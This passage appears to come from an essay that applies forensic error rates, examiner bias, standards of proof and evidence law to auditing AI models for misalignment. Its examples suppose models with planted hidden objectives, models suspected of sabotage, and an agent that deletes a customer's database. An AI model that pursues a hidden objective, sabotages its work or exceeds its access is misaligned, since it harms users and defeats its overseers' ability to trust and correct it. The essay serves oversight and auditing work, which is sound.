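In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended measuring such errors directly. Researchers give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST argued that long experience cannot replace these tests, because an examiner who makes a mistake in a real case may never find out.

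For fingerprints, PCAST found two suitable studies. It concluded that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 according to one and 1 in 18 according to the other. These are upper limits that allow for the size of the studies. They matter because an examiner's error rate limits the strength of a match, however rare the matching features are. If *r* is the chance that an innocent person shares the features and *e* is the chance that the examiner wrongly reports a match, then roughly

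P(reported match, if innocent) = *r* + *e*.

If *r* is 1 in 10 million and *e* is 1 in 306, their sum is about 1 in 306, so the likelihood ratio can't be much above 306. A canary test with a false positive rate of one in a billion is limited in the same way if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the auditor has mixed up the files.

Even when researchers know the correct answers, they must choose how to count inconclusive ones. PCAST found only one suitable study of firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. In 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases fired from different guns, the examiners correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times, and called the other 735 inconclusive. The false positive rate is 1.0% if the inconclusive answers stay in the total and 1.5% without them. Some critics want to count "inconclusive" as an error when the evidence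 was good enough for a correct answer. If all 735 were errors, the error rate would be 35%. Examiners may also take more care, or say "inconclusive" more often, when they know they are being tested.

An auditor should therefore decide in advance how to count a verdict of "unclear", and test the method on models known to be innocent as well as on models with a planted objective. *AuditBench* includes only models with a planted objective. If a method flags none of *n* innocent models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 innocent models and flag none of them. The models would also have to differ, because 300 models trained the same way might all share one misleading quirk.

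### What judges must check

The Supreme Court had already made error rates a legal question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects. Many courts had admitted scientific evidence if other experts in the field generally accepted the method. The Court held that federal trial judges must check that the evidence is reliable. It suggested that they consider:

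- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it in publications
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards for using it
- whether scientists generally accept it

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. The rule's drafters added this because many judges had been leaving it to the jury to decide whether the conditions were met.

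Critics say that judges enforce these requirements weakly in criminal cases, and the hair testimony continued for years after *Daubert*. A 2009 National Academy of Sciences report found that judges rarely excluded or limited forensic testimony offered by prosecutors. In an earlier survey of court decisions, the law professor Michael Risinger found that companies facing civil suits often got the other side's experts excluded, while criminal defendants seldom did. Many criminal defendants can't afford an expert of their own, and judges are reluctant to reject a method that courts have accepted for decades. Green and colleagues expect most courts to let jurors hear flawed statistical evidence and decide how much weight to give it, which jurors can't do well if they don't know the method's error rate.

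Rule 702 may also leave a gap, because it governs witnesses and a party might present a program's output without calling an expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the reliability requirements that Rule 702 sets for experts, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule is not in force and would need approval from the judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court. Congress could still block it, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. If adopted, it could apply to an automated auditor's finding that a model was deceptive, when a party offers the finding without an expert.

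### Examiners who know the expected answer

A study with known answers can underestimate how often examiners err in a real investigation, where they may know whom the police suspect. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people in March 2004, Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI. A computer search of the FBI's database produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners concluded that one of the prints was his.

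In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. An independent expert appointed by the court agreed that the print was Mayfield's. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologized.

The Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed the case in 2006, found several causes. The two men's prints were unusually similar, and searching a database of tens of millions of people makes finding such a coincidence much more likely. If 1 person in 10 million has a print that close, a database of 40 million will contain about four such people, all possibly innocent. The same selection problem arose in de Berk's case.

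The examiners had also reasoned backwards. After finding some real similarities, they began to see details of Mayfield's clear print in the blurred one from Madrid, and they explained away the differences. The later examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been.

Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a man convicted in a terrorism case. The inspector general found that the examiners did not know this when they first identified him, so it can't have caused the original error. But they learned of it later, and it probably made them less willing to reconsider when the Spanish police disagreed.

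### Dror's experiments

The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues used the Mayfield case to test how much such expectations affect experts. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. It was actually a pair that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

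The result is striking, but the sample was tiny and the hint was very strong. In another experiment, Dror and David Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. For half of the pairs, they added information that police often supply, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed their earlier answers on 4 of the 24 pairs with this information and on 2 of the 24 without it. A difference of two answers is weak evidence that the information mattered. The two changes without it are also worrying, because they suggest that examiners sometimes disagree with themselves for no obvious reason.

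Dror and the DNA specialist Greg Hampikian studied a mixed DNA sample from a rape case in which one of the accused had testified against the others. The two original analysts had said that one suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and 4 called the data inconclusive. This suggests that knowing about the case influenced the original analysts, although their laboratory may also have interpreted such data differently.

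Green and colleagues discuss a later experiment in which forensic pathologists were more likely to call a child's death a homicide when told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Race and caretaker changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also set off a dispute over whether the difference was bias. Some pathologists argue that who was looking after a child is relevant to how the child died. Dror and his colleagues reply that this goes beyond what a pathologist should consider. Green and colleagues add that if the pathologist and the court both consider who the caretaker was, the court will count the same fact twice.

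### Blinding an audit

Green and colleagues recommend having a case manager who knows everything about the case decide what needs testing. Each examiner gets only the information the test requires and records a conclusion before learning more. They note that simply telling people to ignore their expectations doesn't work well.

Judges have not always agreed that case information should be withheld from experts. In *R v Clark*, the Court of Appeal said that a pathologist should hear the proposed explanations for a death before examining the body, because the examination alters it and may destroy evidence that could have tested them. This is a good reason to tell the pathologist which injuries to look for, but a weaker reason to reveal whom the police suspect.

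Auditors can usually avoid this conflict, because reading a transcript doesn't damage it. A case manager can mix transcripts from the suspected model with transcripts from ordinary models, remove the models' names, and ask graders to score them all. The graders should write down what they think each model was doing before they see the accusation or one another's scores. Afterwards, someone who knows the full context can look for explanations the graders missed, as long as the first scores stay on record.

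The problem remains when a second AI model does the grading. Telling the grader that the transcript comes from a model suspected of sabotage may affect the grade, much as news of a confession might affect a fingerprint examiner. The auditor can measure this effect by submitting the same transcripts with and without that information. If the grades differ, the auditor should leave the information out and grade the transcripts again.

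## How much proof is needed, and who must supply it

Blind grading can improve an auditor's estimate of how likely it is that a model is misaligned, but the auditor still has to decide how to act on that estimate. How much proof a decision needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a 10% chance of rain is enough reason to carry an umbrella but not to cancel a wedding.

### Deriving a threshold

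Suppose an auditor thinks that a model is misaligned with probability *p*. Let *Cf* be the cost of a false accusation, or of any other action against a model that isn't misaligned. Let *Cm* be the cost of a miss, which is failing to act against a model that is. If the auditor acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cf*. If the auditor does nothing, it is *p* × *Cm*. Acting is cheaper on average when

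*p* × *Cm* > (1 − *p*) × *Cf*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Cm*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) uses this reasoning to explain why courts have different standards of proof. In a civil suit over money, wrongly ruling for the plaintiff is about as bad as wrongly ruling for the defendant, so the threshold is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 90%.

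Judges disagree about how probable guilt must be for a criminal conviction. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Thomson (1986) cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with a probability of 100%, while more than two thirds put it at 95% or less. By the formula, a threshold of 100% would make sense only if acquitting a guilty person did no harm.

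The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this threshold doesn't guarantee ten false acquittals for every false conviction. Suppose the evidence gives a 99% chance of guilt in 900 trials and a 1% chance in another 100. Jurors who apply the threshold correctly will convict about 9 innocent people and acquit about 1 guilty one. The ratio of errors depends on both the threshold and the strength of the evidence across all the cases.

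*Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues for thinking about legal thresholds the way doctors think about treatment. A doctor should weigh how likely the patient is to have the disease, how much the treatment would help if so, and how much it would hurt if not. It would be confused to decide by asking how many healthy patients should suffer side effects to keep one sick patient from going untreated.

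### One model, four responses

Suppose 1 model in 100 is misaligned, and an auditor examining one model finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a misaligned model as in an aligned one. The odds that this model is misaligned rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

The auditor could require a person to approve the model's riskier commands. Suppose that leaving a misaligned model unsupervised would be 19 times as harmful as needlessly supervising an innocent one. Supervision is then justified if the probability of misalignment is above 1/20, or 5%, and the evidence meets that threshold. If needless supervision does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1.7 units from doing nothing and 0.9 from supervision, so the auditor should supervise the model even though it is probably innocent.

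The same evidence doesn't justify a public finding that the model is misaligned. A false finding could badly hurt the developer, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that sensational reports make later, true ones less credible. If a false finding does nine times as much harm as a missed one, the probability of misalignment must be at least 90% to justify announcing it. An auditor who announced such findings at a probability of 9% would be wrong about 91% of the time.

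The table gives thresholds for four responses, using invented costs.

| Response | Assumed costs | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | A miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm | 2% | about 2 |
| Restricting the model | A miss costs 19 times as much | 5% | about 5 |
| Withdrawing the model | A miss costs 3 times as much | 25% | 33 |
| Publicly accusing the model | A false accusation costs 9 times as much as a miss | 90% | 891 |

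The weight given to a miss must reflect only the harm that the response would prevent. If requiring human approval would prevent only half the harm, the 19 in the example becomes 9.5 and the threshold rises to 9.5%, just above the 9.2% that the evidence supports. Likewise, once restrictions prevent most of the harm, withdrawing the model would prevent less, so withdrawal needs stronger evidence. More testing requires few resources, but it is worth doing only if some possible result would change the auditor's decision.

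*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists other options between doing nothing and stopping deployment, such as giving the safety team more staff and computing power. Taking these steps doesn't accuse anyone, so they can have low thresholds of proof too.

An auditor can also choose how strongly to word a report. Thomson observes that someone who says "I know" invites others to rely on the claim, while someone who says "it is highly probable" leaves them to judge the risk. If a friend asks whether there is cold chicken in the refrigerator, remembering putting it there is enough to say "I know", unless something terrible would happen if the chicken were missing, in which case the speaker should look first. An auditor whose figure is 9% should report it with the evidence for it, so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

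### The gatecrashers and the blue bus

The formula depends only on how probable an accusation is. Many lawyers and philosophers think the kind of evidence that makes it probable matters too.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", so the organizers could sue every spectator and win all 1,000 cases, including the 499 against people who had paid. Most people think the organizers shouldn't win any of them.

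In a similar puzzle, a bus injures a woman who can't tell what color it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town, but most people don't think this is enough to make the company pay. In a real case like this one, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the plaintiff showed that a bus had caused her accident and that the defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. The Massachusetts court said the "mathematical chances" perhaps favored her, but this wasn't enough.

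Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that courts will accept a witness who recognized the bus as blue, even if she is right only about 70% of the time. Courts will usually reject evidence that the blue-bus company has 70% of the market, although relying on it is no more likely to lead to a mistake.

### Evidence that the fact would have caused

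Thomson argues that people find the evidence in such cases inadequate because it lacks a causal connection to the disputed fact. In her version, a taxi causes a crash, and six in ten of the town's taxis belong to Red Cab. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would supply the connection, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way. Evidence that Red Cab gave its drivers a drunken party that evening would also supply it, because the party could have caused the crash. The company's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to the crash.

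This still allows some statistics. Suppose an employer's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant, so Thomson counts the figures as evidence about that applicant's case.

She admits that causal evidence needn't be more reliable than statistics, but she thinks it unjust to impose liability when only luck would make the verdict true. If a man holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, we can be 95% confident that he will lose, but we don't know that he will. A jury that relied only on Red Cab's share of the taxis would be in the same position.

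A defendant may reasonably reply that a verdict that is right by luck is better than a wrong one. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two legal systems we would choose for our children: one that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first system is hard to justify.

### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably not have called it blue, and a court relying on the witness would not have blamed Blue Bus. But a court relying on market share would still have blamed the company, because it would still have had 70% of the market.

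They don't think courts should exclude accurate evidence merely because it fails to support knowledge. Their legal argument concerns incentives. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and knows that 98% of the crowd has sneaked in. If courts convict on that figure, he will be punished whether or not he pays, so convicting on insensitive evidence weakens his reason to obey the law.

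A rule based on market share would have a similar flaw. Blue Bus would pay for all the unidentified accidents though it caused only 80% of them, and its rival would pay for none. But taken alone, the argument from incentives would also count against evidence of motive, because a person's motive for a crime usually exists before they decide whether to commit it. Few people object to evidence of motive, and Enoch and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

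Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, gives counterexamples. In one, Sarah is walking to a pub to watch a match when she sees people sneaking into the stadium and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70% of the crowd didn't pay. If she hadn't sneaked in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The court's belief that she sneaked in is therefore sensitive, but the case against her seems no better than the case against anyone else in the crowd.

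In another of his examples, Hannah climbs the fence first and hundreds of people copy her. Her act therefore causes the statistic that the organizers use against her, and he presents this too as a problem for the causal account. He also objects that an innocent person has no guilt that could cause anything, so the causal account seems to imply that a court can never reasonably convict an innocent person on strong but misleading evidence.

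These two objections are stronger against the definition that Blome-Tillmann attributes to Thomson than against what Thomson wrote. She asks whether jurors have enough reason to believe that the causal connection exists. They can have good reason and still be wrong, and in Hannah's case they have no reason, since nobody has told them that Hannah went first. Sarah's case remains a problem for sensitivity.

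Refusing to rely on bare statistics also has a drawback. Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* discusses workers who developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Doctors thought at the time that a single fiber could cause the disease. No worker could prove which employer's fiber was responsible, so under the ordinary rules every employer would have escaped liability. British courts eventually made an exception, beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. A general ban on bare statistics would have left all of these workers without compensation in order to protect each employer from an unfair verdict.

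### Does an auditor need the same limit?

An auditor who restricts a model is managing a risk and needn't blame anyone. Enoch and colleagues suggest that using statistics may not seem suspicious when the aim is to take precautions or allocate resources. Suppose auditors have found hidden objectives in 30 of 100 models fine-tuned on a certain dataset, and a developer releases another model fine-tuned on it. The 30% figure is a bare statistic about the new model, but it is a good reason to keep the model away from sensitive systems until someone tests it.

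A public accusation is closer to a verdict. Even if 95 of the 100 models had hidden objectives, the auditor should report that fact about the dataset, not announce that an untested model has one. The announcement would be the same whether or not the developer had tried to remove the problem, so it would give developers little reason to try. Restrictions can have the same effect, which is a good reason to lift them when a model passes further tests.

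Auditors can often test for sensitivity directly by rerunning a model without the suspected cause. A canary is sensitive by design, because its random string would almost certainly not rank first if the model hadn't trained on it.

### Evidence that one side holds

Some legal scholars explain the bus puzzle differently. They say it is suspicious when a plaintiff offers nothing but a market share, and a court should ask what happened to the other evidence it would expect to see. An outside auditor may have little evidence because the developer has the rest.

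The Court of King's Bench dealt with withheld evidence in *Armory v Delamirie* in 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, the boy refused, and the apprentice gave him back an empty socket. The boy sued but couldn't prove what the jewel was worth. According to the passage reprinted in Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, the Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should "presume the strongest against him". The jury awarded the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket.

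Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It is justified partly because a goldsmith with a cheap jewel would have shown it in court. The rule also prevents people from profiting by hiding evidence, which is a reason to apply it even when the hidden jewel may have been ordinary.

A refusal to hand over evidence proves less when innocent people often refuse too. Suppose the model with a 9% chance of being misaligned comes from a developer who withholds its logs, and that 90% of developers with damaging logs would do the same. If 30% of other developers would also withhold theirs, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of misalignment to 23%. If 75% would, because their lawyers refuse every such request, the probability rises only to 11%. Neither probability is nearly high enough to justify a public accusation.

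The goldsmith's case was also easier than most because the boy had already shown that the shop took his jewel, and the inference only settled its value. An auditor with no other evidence against a developer shouldn't treat the developer's silence as proof of wrongdoing.

### The barrel and the operating room

An accident can itself be evidence of fault. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell on a man walking past a shop in Liverpool. He couldn't say what the workers upstairs had done wrong. The Court of Exchequer held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the shop's owner had to show otherwise. Lawyers call this doctrine res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

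*Liability for Possible Wrongs* points out that the doctrine, in its usual form, lets a plaintiff win on a bare probability slightly above 50%. If so, courts are less hostile to statistics than the bus puzzle suggests. On Thomson's account, the fallen barrel is still better evidence than a market share, because carelessness would have caused it to fall.

The doctrine relies on long experience with barrels. Auditors have much less experience with alarming behavior in models, and the ten benign explanations discussed earlier show that such behavior often happens without misalignment. If an agent deletes a customer's database, that is weak evidence that the agent meant harm, but it may be much better evidence that someone gave the agent too much access.

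In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California extended the doctrine to a group. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with a pain in his shoulder that developed into a lasting injury. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had been in charge of his body or the equipment could be called on to explain what had happened. Otherwise they could all have avoided liability by keeping quiet.

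When the case went back for trial, the defendants who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, and the judge found against them anyway. Some of them were probably telling the truth. A duty to explain can therefore punish people who don't know what happened, even though it works well against those who do.

### When should a developer have to explain?

Asking for an explanation burdens a developer far less than finding it at fault, so it should require less evidence. Similarly, an employer in a discrimination case must give its reason well before a court decides whether that reason was false. It seems fair to ask when there is specific evidence about a model, the developer controls the records that could confirm or refute it, and outsiders can't get those records elsewhere. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, for example, only OpenAI can check whether its training data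 included the mathematicians' drafts.

Boadle could have asked his workers who was handling the barrel, but a developer can hand over every log and still not know why its model acted as it did. A failure to explain is therefore much weaker evidence than a refusal to produce the logs, so auditors should mainly ask for the records and for the chance to rerun the model.

Several companies may also hold different parts of the record, as when one builds an agent, another deploys it and a third runs the software it damaged. An auditor can reasonably ask each company for its logs, but blaming all three because none of the logs shows the cause would repeat the mistake made in Ybarra's retrial.

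### Trade secrets, privacy and missing records

Developers have good reasons to resist some requests. A rival could learn a lot from an inventory of training data, and might make an accusation just to see it. But a neutral examiner could search the inventory for a particular novel and report only whether it was there. If a developer refuses even that, the need to protect trade secrets does not explain the refusal well, and the adverse inference becomes stronger.

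Privacy is harder to protect, because the logs contain other people's conversations. In 2025 *The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI obtained an order requiring the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The order to save new conversations ended that September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Sampling protects most users and may be enough to show how often a model reproduces news articles, but it won't help an investigator who needs one particular conversation.

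Records can also be missing for innocent reasons. Companies delete old logs to save money or protect users, and an agent's files may change before anyone notices a problem. American federal courts allow for this. A judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.

If nobody has to keep logs, missing logs prove little, and a developer that fears adverse inferences may prefer to keep none. Once developers have a clear duty to keep logs and most honest ones comply, missing logs become unusual among innocent companies and are therefore better evidence against a company that lost them.

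*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate replies from live outside services when a rerun needs them. That could help, but an investigator would need to check that the simulated replies didn't change the model's behavior.

### What developers must keep or disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give it to regulators on request, and publish a summary of their training data. The summary needn't list individual works, so a novelist may not learn from it whether her book was included. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

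A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must give a reason and keep the full version for five years. Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

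These laws mostly serve regulators and the general public. An author or a rival company that wants the underlying records usually has to sue first. Under American law, a company generally has to preserve evidence for a lawsuit only once it can reasonably expect one, and by then it may have deleted the relevant logs.

When an agent misbehaves while its developer is using it internally, the available records depend largely on the developer's record-keeping. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor their internal coding agents. Monitoring can catch a bad action, but investigators can rerun it later only if the company also saved the records.
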